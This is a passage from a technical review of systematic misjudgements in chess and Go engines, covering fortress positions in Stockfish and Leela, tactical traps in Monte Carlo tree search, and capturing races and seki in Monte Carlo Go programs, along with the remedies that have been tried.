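| Team, choosing a player by its search results | 41.5 | 49.7 |
| Team, counting any player's correct answer | 43.4 | 54.7 |

In the long test, the single network solved 24 positions, while 29 were solved by at least one member of the team. But picking the right member for each position required already knowing the answers. When the team had to choose which player to trust, it did no better than player 0. The team's variety produced more correct scores, but the search results did not show which ones to believe.

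Stockfish 15 solved more positions than the single network, and nearly eight more with 20 minutes than with 2, so search corrects some of these errors. The researchers' notes on the variations suggest that it works better when there are fewer possible move sequences. An online version of Stockfish recognised Penrose's position as a draw if Black had one bishop, but not with two or three. The researchers also note that a version of the position with seven bishops is harder to judge by calculation alone because it allows more move sequences. Crystal had a large lead over Stockfish 15 at 2 minutes but led by only one position at 20, so its changes mostly helped it reach the right score sooner.

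In a separate experiment, the researchers started half of AlphaZero's self-play games from the test positions, without giving it the solutions. This training raised the share of positions solved by a smaller, quickly trained version from 3.6 percent to 96.2 percent. When the researchers also started some games with the fifty-move count partly run down, the network solved all 53 positions. Those games reached the draw sooner, so the network could learn from the draw more easily.

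A network trained on 36 randomly chosen positions solved 15 of the remaining 17, most of which were variations of positions it had seen. A network trained on everything except Penrose's original position and its variations solved only 2 of those 17. Fifteen of them are draws, so a network that judged every locked position a draw would have scored well. This one had learned particular patterns of locked pieces and misjudged new ones. Adding a few known fortresses to an engine's training may therefore leave it vulnerable to unfamiliar ones.

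### What a fortress is worth to an opponent

Misjudging fortresses meets most of the conditions for an exploitable weakness. The error always favours the side with more material, deeper search often fails to remove it, and an engine that overrates a fortress will choose moves that lead to it. But an opponent normally gains only half a point. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a perfect opponent can already get half a point from the starting position, so fortresses add nothing to Stockfish's exploitability. They help an opponent who has made mistakes and needs to draw from a lost position.

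Misjudging fortresses has a limited effect on match results. The Spectator Australia notes that Stockfish won the April 2025 match despite drawing the fortress game. Lichess reported that Stockfish beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in a 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that year. Leela would have had to draw 15 of the games it lost to level the score. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design has since added more than 100 Elo points to Leela's strength and brought tournament victories over Stockfish. The paper presents this as a gain in general strength and does not attribute it to fortresses.

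Human players have little chance of steering Stockfish into a fortress because they rarely survive long enough to try. Nakamura drew against a chess bot called Mittens with his old blocking methods, according to Zahavy and colleagues. But in 2025 a version of Leela beat him 14–2 in online blitz even though it started each game without a knight.

An opponent could win if the engine damaged its own position while trying to avoid the draw, as Rybka did. In the forum thread *Here's an idea*, the developer of the Joker engine writes that his programs ignore the fifty-move count because, when they took it into account, they made pointless sacrifices to restart it in drawn positions and often lost. Stockfish's rook sacrifice in April 2025 looked similar, but its position was still safe enough to draw.

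A related error did cost Stockfish a game. In game 163 of the 21st rapid Computer Chess Championship, Leela pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped Stockfish's rook on b3. Monroe and Chalmers report that Stockfish's score turned negative only several moves later, after searches of hundreds of millions of positions, and Leela won. As with a fortress, the evaluation gave full value to a piece that could not do anything. To check that their own network was responding to the trap, they removed the white pawn on b2, which lets the rook escape. The network's policy for b4 fell from 37 to 5 percent, and its estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 40 to 17 percent, even though Black was now a pawn better off. This kind of misjudgement is more dangerous than a fortress because the opponent can win by exploiting the trapped piece.

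### Why testing leaves rare errors in place

Stockfish's developers generally keep a change only if it makes the engine stronger in games against the previous version. Volunteers' computers play these games through a system called Fishtest. The results come in as a running likelihood ratio, and the test stops when they are 19 times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. (The records show this as a limit of 2.94, the natural logarithm of 19.)

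Stockfish's *Releases* (2026) records tests of a new network design from February 2026. In 189,184 fast games, the design won 49,649 and lost 49,635, and it failed a test meant to distinguish a gain of about 2 Elo points from no gain. In 37,902 slower games, it won 9,833 and lost 9,509, an advantage of about 3 Elo points, and it passed. The developers adopted it because of the slower games, so they use some judgement in applying the rule.

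If a change that only repairs fortresses saves half a point in one game out of 1,000, it gains 0.0005 points per game. Between equal opponents, one Elo point is worth about 0.0014 points per game, so the gain is about a third of an Elo point, which even a test of this size would struggle to detect. Checking for fortresses also takes time that the engine could spend searching. Quality Chess' *Chasing the unachievable* explains that it is hard to run such a check only when necessary, because a simple criterion will either miss many fortresses or trigger the check too often, and a sophisticated one is slow in itself. Writing each type of fortress into the evaluation function is no easier, according to a contributor to the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling*, because there are too many types.

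A version of Stockfish that recognised fortresses would gain half points against its predecessor by drawing games that the older version scored as wins. The main obstacle is that there would be too few of these half points to make much difference. Testing an engine against its predecessor can also hide errors that both versions share, but this matters less here. The developers can reply that they are right to ignore such a small gain, since the purpose of the engine is to win games. Crystal is for people who want to analyse particular positions, for whom a fortress scored at +7 is wrong, however rarely it comes up.

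### What changed in 2026

General improvements to an engine can also repair rare errors along the way. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", according to its developers, who credit a technique called correction history and other search refinements. The engine records how far the search result differed from the network's score, groups these differences by features such as the pawn structure, and adjusts the network's scores for later positions that share those features.

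Correction history suits fortresses because their pawns stay in place. Suppose the network scores every position with a certain locked chain at +500, and the search finds that several of them end in stalemate or a forced repetition, scored 0. The engine then lowers its score for other positions with the same chain, even where it has not found the draw. But if every line within the search depth ends at +500, the search result matches the network's score and there is nothing to correct. Correction history should therefore help most in positions like the simpler Penrose variations, and least where the side ahead has many pieces and pawn moves to spare.

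Version 19, released in September 2026, may also help because it removed a second, smaller network that Stockfish had used since version 16.1 when one side was far ahead in material. A quick estimate was usually good enough in those positions, but they include fortresses held with a large material deficit. The developers report better play in positions where the small network had done poorly. The new main network also has inputs for pairs of pawns, which could make locked chains easier to recognise.

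The developers published no test results on fortresses for either version, and both Leela games described above used earlier versions. Rerunning the 53 positions with versions 15, 18 and 19, at the same 2 and 20 minutes, would show how much of the error remains.

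## Tactical traps and sampling-based search in chess

Alpha-beta search fails on fortresses because no line within its search depth changes the score. Monte Carlo tree search has more trouble when a single reply a few plies away decides the game.

### What counts as a trap

*On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a move as leading into a level-*k* search trap if the opponent can then force a win within *k* plies. The opponent makes the first and last of those plies, so *k* is always odd, and at level 1 the opponent wins immediately.

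The quickest checkmate in chess is a level-1 trap. White opens by moving a pawn to f3, and Black moves one to e5. If White then moves a pawn to g4, Black has thirty legal replies, and only one of them, queen to h4, is checkmate.

Ramanujan and his co-authors measured how common traps are by examining the positions in 200 grandmaster games after 15, 31, 47 and 63 plies and checking whether the player to move could step into a trap of level 5 or lower. After 47 plies, about 12 percent of the positions contained one. This counts every legal move that loses quickly, including moves no grandmaster would consider, so the figure shows how often a careless program could lose quickly but is a poor guide to how tempting the losing moves look.

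Most mistakes in chess lose a piece rather than the whole game. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) therefore defines a soft trap as a move after which the opponent can force a gain of at least some fixed amount, as measured by an evaluation function, within *k* plies. In one of the paper's examples, Black is in check and moves the king to h8. White then traps a rook by pushing a pawn to f5, and Black ends up giving a queen and a rook for White's queen. A 2-ply search recommends the king move, while an 8-ply search finds the right defence, a pawn move to g6.

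Of 50 complete grandmaster games, 52 percent had at least one position where the 2-ply and 8-ply searches disagreed substantially about the value of the best move. A game has dozens of positions, so this condition is much easier to meet than the one behind the 12 percent figure for single positions.

### Why the average stays high

Suppose that after White's g4, MCTS scores the twenty-nine harmless replies at 0.50, an even game, and also values any reply it has not yet tried at 0.50. Under the selection rule given earlier for KataGo, all thirty replies then tie on value, and only the exploration bonus separates them. That bonus is proportional to $P/(1+n)$, where $P$ is the policy network's probability for a reply and $n$ is the number of visits it has had. If queen to h4 has probability $p$, it gets its first visit only after every other reply has had about $P/p$ visits. Since the probabilities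 add up to 1, this takes roughly $1/p$ visits in total.

The first visit finds the checkmate, but the average still has to absorb it. Ramanujan and his co-authors give a formula for the delay. If a position has had $n$ visits with an average of $v$, and every further visit scores 1, the number of further visits needed to bring the average up to $\tau$ is

$$n\,\frac{\tau - v}{1-\tau}.$$

Raising Black's average at a position from 0.50 to 0.60 takes a quarter as many new visits as the search has already made there. The same change lowers White's average from 0.50 to 0.40.

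| Probability of queen to h4 in the policy network | Visits before the search first tries it | Further visits until White's average falls to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | at most 29 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,500 |

Even after that, the program may play g4. Suppose White's best alternative has an average of 0.48. In the middle row, g4's average drops below 0.48 after 42 more visits. But MCTS generally plays the move with the most visits, and g4 already has more than 1,000, so the alternative has to overtake it in visits before time runs out.

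Alpha-beta search needs only two plies here. It finds the checkmate among Black's replies and marks g4 as lost, however good the other twenty-nine replies are for White. In general, a search of $k+1$ plies exposes a level-*k* trap. With thirty moves in every position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta has to examine about 1.6 million positions to search the 8 plies that a level-7 trap requires, which takes Stockfish a few milliseconds at its top speed. Stockfish does not search every move to the same depth, which is why Plaskett's puzzle delayed it. Soft traps beyond the search depth also catch alpha-beta engines, as when Stockfish's rook was trapped in the game against Leela described above.

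Deeper traps are harder for MCTS because the difficulty repeats at each level. In a level-3 trap, Black's winning move threatens a checkmate that White cannot prevent. The move looks ordinary on the first visits because the search has not yet found the checkmates. When the search finds one, White's average score for that defence falls and the search tries another, where Black's mating move may again be hard to find. Black's move looks winning only after the search has refuted every defence.

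Ramanujan and his co-authors measured this effect in artificial games with two moves in every position. Every two plies added between the winning player's decisive moves multiplied the search time by about 2.4. Search time also depended on early luck. In one set of games, the wrong first move led to better-looking positions on average, and the opponent's refutation lay deep in the tree. The search settled on the right move after about 560 samples if the first few happened to favour that move, and after about 3,800 if they did not.

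The same averaging can make a program miss its own winning moves. Klein describes a position in which White sacrifices the queen and then wins with one specific combination. Random continuations seldom include it, so the sacrifice looks like a lost queen.

### How UCT fared in chess

The first experiments used UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), the basic form of MCTS. Its exploration bonus is $c\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n$ is the number of visits to the move and $c$ is a constant. UCT has no policy network and tries every move once before repeating any, so a low policy probability could not have caused its failures.

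Ramanujan and colleagues took one chess position for each of four trap levels and let UCT examine as many positions as a minimax search would need to find the trap. Minimax gives the same result as alpha-beta but doesn't skip irrelevant lines. UCT scored new positions by random playouts, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The correct score for each trap move was −1.

| Level of the trap | UCT's score for its own best move | UCT's score for the trap move |
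|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower every time, but at levels 5 and 7 the gap was 0.01 or less on a two-point scale. A further test, meant to rule out too few visits as the cause, started the search from the position after the trap move, so that every sample passed through it. At level 3 the score fell quickly to −1. At levels 5 and 7 it generally stayed above −0.15 even after UCT had searched ten times as many positions as minimax needed, although some runs found the level-7 win after about five times as many. On the level-7 trap, UCT spent about 95 percent of its samples beyond the seventh ply, even though it had not yet found the win.

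Four positions are a small sample, and random playouts are a poor guide in chess. The researchers' second paper replaced the playouts with the evaluation function of GNU Chess, an open-source engine. With 100 samples per move, this version of UCT scored 85.5 percent against the playout version with 10,000 samples. Yet even with 50,000 samples, it was only about as strong as a 2-ply minimax search using the same evaluation function.

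Averaging had an advantage when neither program used chess knowledge. When minimax also used random playouts, one for each position at the end of its search, UCT scored 74 percent against the 2-ply version and 96 percent against the 6-ply version with equal numbers of positions. Taking the maximum over single random playouts favors lucky results, and averaging reduces their effect. Averaging is therefore better suited to noisy scores, and minimax to positions where one exact reply matters.

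### When more search makes the choice worse

In the early 1980s researchers found artificial games in which a deeper minimax search chose worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) attributes it to forced wins in the middle of the game tree that the evaluation function fails to recognise.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, found the same effect in UCT. They invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves gives it up with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. The rate ranges from 0, where no move is a mistake, to 1, where only one move is safe.

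Averaging can fail even if the program scores every position perfectly. For example, suppose each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. White is winning and must choose between the winning and the losing move. The table gives the share of positions won for White at various depths below that choice.

| Plies below the choice | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
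| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Both columns approach two thirds. A small search averages over the top rows, where the moves differ clearly. A larger search that samples evenly adds more positions from the bottom rows, where the moves look the same. Minimax with the same perfect scores would choose the correct move after one ply.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT behaves this way at a critical rate of 1 if $c$ is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a search of $N$ positions. At 100 positions that is about 330, while 0.4 worked best in the chess experiments, so the theorem covers only searches that explore almost indiscriminately. In simulations, the effect appeared at much lower values of $c$. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and varied the search from 10 to 100,000 samples. At a critical rate of 1, more samples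 led to worse choices for every $c$ and number of moves per position tested. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large $c$, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search, using scores drawn from the same imperfect evaluations, also got worse with depth at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish 13 to estimate critical rates in sets of about 20,000 chess positions, to see whether chess resembles these games. Between 40 and 50 percent of the positions had a rate above 0.9. But they counted a position as won for whichever side Stockfish scored even slightly higher, so a move that changes the score from +10 to −10 centipawns counts as throwing away a win, although both positions are probably draws. Critical rates in chess are therefore likely to be lower than these figures. Nearby chess positions also tend to have similar values,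 which earlier work had found to protect minimax from the effect. Nguyen and Ramanujan demonstrated the effect only in their artificial games and left open whether it occurs in real ones.

### Remedies

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, 2014) describes MCTS-Solver, an extension that stores proven wins and losses in the tree alongside the averages. If one reply wins by force, the search marks the move before it as lost and stops sampling it. In the example above, the first visit to queen to h4 would prove the preceding move lost, making the 2,500 further visits in the bottom row of the table unnecessary. The search would still need the 10,000 visits before it, because a solver can only use a win that the search has reached. The solver also doesn't help with soft traps, where the opponent gains a rook but the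 game goes on.

Minimax backups do work for soft traps. Rémi Coulom's version switches from the average to the value of the best reply once a position has had enough visits. Lanctot and his co-authors instead keep two numbers for each position, the usual average $\bar V$ and a minimax value $m$ built from an evaluation function, and guide the search by

$$(1-w)\,\bar V + w\,m.$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.4, a move with an average of 0.50 and a minimax value of 0.10 scores 0.34. Including the average keeps one bad evaluation from determining the score, as it can with minimax alone.

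They tested this in Breakthrough, a game known for its traps, in which pieces race to the far side of a chessboard. The new program won 82.3 percent of 1,000 games against an otherwise identical one, and between 64 and 82 percent against Coulom's method, depending on when that method switched. In Lines of Action, another board game, adding the technique to a champion program with all its other refinements raised its score to only 50.6 percent over 32,000 games.

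Traps had motivated the work, but the researchers could not show that the gain came from avoiding them. They could not construct a Breakthrough position where their method handled a trap better, and their method did not solve a set of Lines of Action endgames any faster. In their experience, MCTS-Solver and playouts that take immediate wins already dealt with shallow traps.

In *Similarity Measures based on Local Game Trees*, Evans and Turrini (2019) proposed reusing what the search had learned about one trap to recognise another. Their best measure compares the shape of the trees of possible moves below two positions, and it matched chess traps to later positions in the same trap with 85 percent accuracy. Simpler measures, which compare the moves themselves, flagged between 39 and 49 percent of harmless positions as similar to a trap, so a program using them would waste much of its time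 checking false alarms.

A search guided by a learned policy network tries the winning reply almost immediately if the network gives it a probability of, say, 0.3. But if the network gives it a probability near zero, the search takes longer to find it than UCT would, because UCT tries every move once before repeating any.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

Ramanujan et al. expected shallow traps to be rare in Go, since the players compete for territory and a game seldom ends abruptly. AlphaGo won its first three games against Lee Sedol in March 2016 and had a strong position for the first half of the fourth. Lee, playing White, then played move 78, which American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) described as brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake and resigned after move 180.

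According to Google, DeepMind's parent company, move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Google gave the same figure for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, and said that there it meant the chance of a human playing the move. By the rule of thumb above, a search would need around 10,000 visits to the preceding position before trying such a move once. This is only a rough indication because AlphaGo's settings were different, but it suggests that AlphaGo had spent little of its search on the move.

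The low probability AlphaGo gave Lee's move 78 cannot explain its later misjudgment, because the stone was already on the board when AlphaGo chose move 79. WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, wrote during the game that the value network's output was about 70 percent at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo had run a new search for each of its moves at 79, 81, 83 and 85.

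Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match and reviewed the game with DeepMind's team, concluded that move 78 did not work but provoked a fatal mistake (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). If he was right, AlphaGo was still winning after move 78 and made the losing mistake at move 79. The slow fall in its estimate suggests that the value network misjudged a series of positions, so the search was averaging bad scores as well as missing a strong reply.

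David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, called such persistent errors delusions. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, he said his team had collected 100 positions that produced them. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, judged all 100 correctly by the end of its training, without any special exercises. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the errors disappeared in roughly the same order.

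This is good evidence that self-play can fix such errors, but the team chose the positions because an earlier program got them wrong. Such a test cannot reveal errors that only the new program makes, or errors that nobody had yet noticed in either program.

### AlphaZero and Leela in chess

AlphaZero still missed long forced wins in chess. Evans and Turrini, citing Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, report that it overlooked one for Black in the sixth game of the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. Stockfish, running on a supercomputer, found the 30-move sequence leading to checkmate.

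In 2021, Leela failed to solve the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, described earlier. Its search tried the winning check early but did not rate it highly enough, soon enough, to shift visits away from the capture. This matches the delay in deep traps, where the search must refute many defences before the average value changes.

Leela's networks have become stronger since 2021, so their first estimates should be higher for winning moves and lower for losing ones, leaving less for the averaging to correct. But Leela's recent wins over Stockfish don't show how much of the 2021 weakness remains, because tournament results reflect all of an engine's strengths and weaknesses.

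To exploit this weakness, an opponent has to calculate better than the engine in tactical positions. Humans can rarely do this, but alpha-beta engines routinely can. The weakness is also usually harder to exploit when the engine has more time to think, because with more visits its search eventually finds the refutation.

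## Capturing races in Monte Carlo Go programs

Early Go programs scored positions with hand-written rules and played poorly, partly because it is hard to write a rule for whether a group will live. In 1998 Martin Müller beat Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the time, after giving it 29 extra stones. In 2006, Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined a search tree with playouts. Coulom's program Crazy Stone and its rivals MoGo, Fuego, Zen and Pachi improved quickly. By 2008 MoGo had beaten a professional on the full board with nine extra stones, according to *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010).

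Monte Carlo Go programs often misjudged capturing races, in which two neighbouring groups of opposite colours each lack two eyes, so each can normally survive only by capturing the other. The players take turns filling each other's liberties. A person can often tell at once who will win by counting the liberties, but the programs scored many decided races as close to even.

### Why playouts get a decided race wrong

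Suppose White wins a race by answering each of *n* threats with the only correct move. A competent player always finds the answers, so the true value for White is 1. In a playout, White plays each correct answer with probability *p*, and one mistake loses the race, so White wins a fraction $p^n$ of the playouts.

| Chance of finding each answer | White's score, 5 answers needed | White's score, 10 answers needed |
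|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

More playouts do not correct these figures. With *p* = 0.8 and five answers, 1,000 playouts give an estimate of 0.328, with a 95 percent margin of about 0.03 either way. Ten million playouts shrink the margin to 0.0003, but the estimate stays around 0.328. By contrast, more visits eventually resolve the search traps described above.

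The table assumes that Black never misses a threat. If Black makes each threat only half the time in playouts, White gets through each step with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the score for five steps rises from 0.33 to 0.59. Mistakes by both sides tend to pull the score towards 0.5. Rimmel and colleagues report that playouts could give each player around a 50 percent chance in a race that one of them had clearly won.

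Fuego misjudged a capturing race in its 2010 game in Barcelona against Shang-Rong Tsai, a strong amateur. Fuego played Black on a 13 by 13 board, with two extra stones. After move 117 White led by about 26.5 points to 18, but Fuego estimated its own chance of winning at 60 percent after more than three million playouts. In *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, Müller (2010) averaged the ownership of each point at the end of the playouts, from −1 for always White to +1 for always Black. White had won a race in the top left, but the points there averaged only about −0.2, so Black owned them in 40 percent of playouts. White's safe stones in the bottom left averaged +0.25, so Black captured them in more than 60 percent. When Müller raised the number of playouts from 10,000 to 10 million, the estimates became more accurate for the top left but not for the bottom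 left.

Müller also followed one playout move by move. White made a random move that destroyed half of one of its own eyes, then one that invited a capture, then one that filled more of its own eye space, and the whole group died. Several similar fights later in the playout ended correctly, but Black won because two had already gone the wrong way.

### Why the search tree does not settle the race

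Tree search selects moves more carefully than playouts do, so it could in principle read the race to the end, but it often fails to. *MCTS with Information Sharing* (2011), by Pachi author Petr Baudiš, attributes this to a version of the horizon effect. In any branch where the search reads the race correctly, the losing side scores badly. The search therefore favors branches in which that side plays elsewhere, leaving the race to the playouts, which misjudge it. Each exchange elsewhere starts a new branch, where the search has to find the whole winning sequence again.

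His example comes from a June 2011 game on an internet Go server between Pachi, running on a cluster of at least 32 machines, and an account named botkiller2. In the playouts, White usually defended a group at the wrong point and was left with one eye, so Pachi scored the group as probably dead. The search would eventually find White's correct defence to a given Black move, but this only lowered that move's score. The search then switched to another Black move and had to find the defence again.

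Many programs of the time made this worse because their search favoured moves that had appeared anywhere in winning playouts. Favouring these moves speeds up the search in most positions, but if the playouts misplay a race, the correct move gets a poor rating and the search may never try it.

### Huang and Müller's tests

Huang and Müller (2013), in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested ten leading programs on 9 by 9 positions. They wanted to separate errors that a better search would fix from those that only better playouts would fix. They suspected that capturing races caused the second kind, but they tested two related situations and left a dedicated set of races to future work.

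In the first set, called "two safe groups", White has two groups that any competent player could keep alive but that often die in playouts. All 15 positions are lost for Black, who is to move, so Black's score should be close to 0. But if each group independently survives in 60 percent of playouts, and White needs both, White wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of playouts and Black's score is 64 percent. Each position had two easier versions in which extra stones made one of the groups clearly alive.

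Huang and Müller ran the programs with 1,000 to 128,000 playouts and counted a position as solved if Black's score was at or below a threshold of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Most of the seven programs that could report their scores failed more than half of the positions even at 0.5, which only requires a program not to rate Black as the favourite. Fuego solved none at 0.3, even with 128,000 playouts, and Gomorra solved one. Several programs did much better when only one group was in doubt, because search could settle a single fight. Zen solved most of the original positions. Its developers had not published their methods but described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge.

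The researchers had adjusted the positions so that Fuego's search could mostly settle one fight but not two, and its poor result is therefore partly by design. The other programs' failures are better evidence of a common weakness.

Some of these positions contain capturing races. Graf, Schaefers and Platzner, in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, examined one with two races, both won for White. The program Gomorra ran 128,000 playouts, and their final scores formed four clusters, one for each combination of results in the two races. One cluster matched the correct outcome, but Gomorra averaged all four and scored the position as a win for Black. It made the same mistake in the four other test positions shown in the paper.

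### Mutual life

Huang and Müller's other set contained 33 positions with mutual life (seki). In a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and neither has two eyes. Whoever fills a shared liberty puts their own group in atari, with a single liberty left, and the opponent can capture it, so both players should leave the area alone, and both groups survive. A playout that chooses randomly among legal moves will eventually fill one of those liberties, and one of the groups dies.

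White was to move in every position and could win with the right choice, sometimes by passing. The table gives the best result that Huang and Müller report for each program across all playout counts.

| Program | Positions solved out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Zen | 33 |
| Steenvreter | 33 |
| Many Faces of Go | 32 |
| Aya | 32 |
| Crazy Stone | 30 |
| GNU Go | 29 |
| Fuego | about half |

Fuego had no rule for mutual life in its playouts. GNU Go, an older program that relies mostly on hand-written knowledge, did better than Fuego on these positions, although Fuego was much stronger overall. Aya solved 27 positions with 1,000 playouts and 32 with 128,000, but extra playouts helped most programs only slightly.

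Müller had written a fix for mutual life in Fuego years before, but he left it out because it slightly reduced the program's overall strength. The same trade-off discourages Stockfish's developers from adding code for fortresses.

### Better playouts and local search

Programmers mostly responded by giving the playouts more Go knowledge. MoGo's developers added a rule for groups whose only eye space is three empty points, in a row or a bend. The opponent kills such a group by playing the middle point, a move that random playouts often missed. Another rule covered races in which a player must make a preparatory move before filling a liberty, because stones that fill it directly would be captured. Rimmel and colleagues show that both rules solved some positions but failed on slightly more complicated ones.

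The rules could also conflict. A playout should avoid putting its own stones in atari in a mutual life, but killing a group with one large eye requires such a move. Baudiš wrote an elaborate test to distinguish the two cases, and he calls the general effort to add ever more specific rules a losing battle.

Playout rules must also handle attack and defence equally well, because playouts that attack well but defend badly misjudge groups under attack. In *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, Huang, Coulom and Lin (2010) therefore tuned playout moves to give the correct result on average rather than to look good individually. The tuned playouts sometimes chose moves that an expert would reject. This tuning can still leave a bias in capturing races if errors elsewhere cancel it out in the average.

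Other work tried to find the important fights automatically. Coulom proposed a measure called criticality, the covariance between owning a point and winning the game:

$$C(x) = P(\text{winner owns } x) - \bigl[P_B(x)\,P_B + P_W(x)\,P_W\bigr]$$

Here $P_B(x)$ is the share of playouts in which Black owns point $x$, $P_B$ is the share that Black wins, and the other two terms are the corresponding shares for White. If a point always belongs to Black, and Black wins 60 percent of playouts, its criticality is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If each player owns a point in half the playouts and whoever owns it always wins, its criticality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Points in an undecided race score highly, so the search can try moves there first.

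Adding criticality raised Pachi's win rate against GNU Go from 57.6 to 66.9 percent. Rimmel and colleagues report no gain in Zen and a very small one in MoGo. None of these results measures the effect on capturing races alone. Graf and colleagues used a similar measure to locate the races behind each cluster of scores, but had not yet used it to choose the program's moves.

A human would read each race separately and remember the result. Baudiš tried to store solutions to local fights and reuse them across the tree, but could not make this work well. Some programs could solve such fights exactly, but they were generally too slow to run inside playouts. In a talk, Müller (2015) still listed as open questions where a local search should start and stop and how to combine it with a whole-board search.

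### Playing when far ahead or behind

Playouts caused a different problem in handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. The programs maximised their chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When a program was far ahead or behind, most playouts ended the same way whatever it played, so good moves were hard to tell from bad ones.

For example, suppose final scores in the playouts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 points. In an even game, a move that gains 3 points raises the win rate from 50 to 56 percent. For a program 40 points behind, the same move raises it from 2.3 to 3.2 percent. The measured win rate varies less between samples when it is near 0, but the program still needs more than four times as many playouts to detect the improvement with the same confidence.

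Baudiš describes how a program that was far ahead made moves that achieved little and let its lead shrink until it was in danger. A program that was far behind chose the moves its playouts misjudged most, which the opponent could often refute easily, whereas strong human players who are far behind wait for mistakes.

The remedy was dynamic komi, which changes the score a program needs in its playouts in order to count them as wins. The real score stays the same. In the example above, giving the program 40 imaginary points makes the game even again. Baudiš tested two versions in Pachi:

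- With a handicap of *H* stones, Pachi adjusted the target by $7H(1 - m/200)$ points at move $m$ and by nothing after move 200. For six stones this means 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100.
- Pachi raised the target by a point when its win rate exceeded 50 percent and lowered it by a point when the rate fell below 45 percent. It stopped giving itself imaginary points near the end, so that it could recognise a lost game and resign.

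The first version helped Pachi considerably when it received extra stones but not when it gave them. The second helped in both cases. In even games on the full board, Pachi with the second version won 54.2 percent against Pachi without dynamic komi at 3.6 minutes per game, and 59.4 percent at 20 minutes. Some people had also adjusted the komi by hand, as Althöfer discusses in a note on Baudiš's work.

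Dynamic komi helps a program compare moves, but it does not correct a misjudged race. If Pachi scored a dead group as alive and so calculated that it was ahead, dynamic komi would only make it play for a larger margin.

### Did opponents exploit it?

Strong players won games this way. At an event on Jeju Island in 2009, humans won 8 of 12 games against four leading programs. Shen-Su Chang, a strong amateur, beat Many Faces of Go once through mutual life and once through a capturing race. MoGo lost a race on the full board and, according to Rimmel and colleagues, detected the loss only after its professional opponent had played the fight out. These players were also stronger than the programs in other ways, so the results do not show how much this weakness contributed to their wins.

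The clearest deliberate attempt to trap a program came in Barcelona, where Chun-Hsun Chou, one of the world's top professionals, was losing to Fuego on the 9 by 9 board. He thought for a long time and set a trap, which he later called making a hole. Fuego fell into it four moves later, and the game turned into a complicated capturing race. At move 46, after ten million playouts, Fuego still estimated its chance of winning at 67 percent, on the assumption that it would get the key point. Chou took that point at move 51, and the estimate fell to 45 percent. It rose again to 56 percent at move 56, although Fuego was losing. Müller does not say whether Chou chose a capturing race because programs handled such races badly.

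A loss to a weaker player is better evidence of a specific weakness than a loss to a stronger one. At the 2012 European Go Congress, Alex Ketelaars, an amateur ranked 1 dan, beat Pachi on a 13 by 13 board by starting several races. Pachi lost only one other game there. If a program scores each lost race as a 40 percent chance and needs to win only one, it estimates its chance of winning at 40 percent with one race, 64 percent with two and 78 percent with three, although the true chance is always 0. An opponent can therefore raise the estimate by starting more races that the program will lose. Ketelaars won only one game, though, and nobody seems to have measured how often the method worked.

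### What value networks changed

AlphaGo combined playouts with a value network, and AlphaGo Zero dropped playouts. A value network evaluates the position directly, so recognising a won race does not depend on ten random replies all being correct. It learns from the results of games in which strong players, human or machine, usually gave the correct replies. Later developers also trained networks on several komi values at once, which helped programs play sensibly when far ahead or behind.

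The network must still evaluate the race correctly. A single liberty can change the true value from 0 to 1, and the correct count may depend on a long sequence that was not in the network's training data. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, an old Japanese collection, is an extreme case, in which stones stay in atari for much of the game. Search can correct the network if it reads far enough. But if the network miscounts the same group in every position the search reaches, extra visits only average the same mistake, just as extra playouts did.

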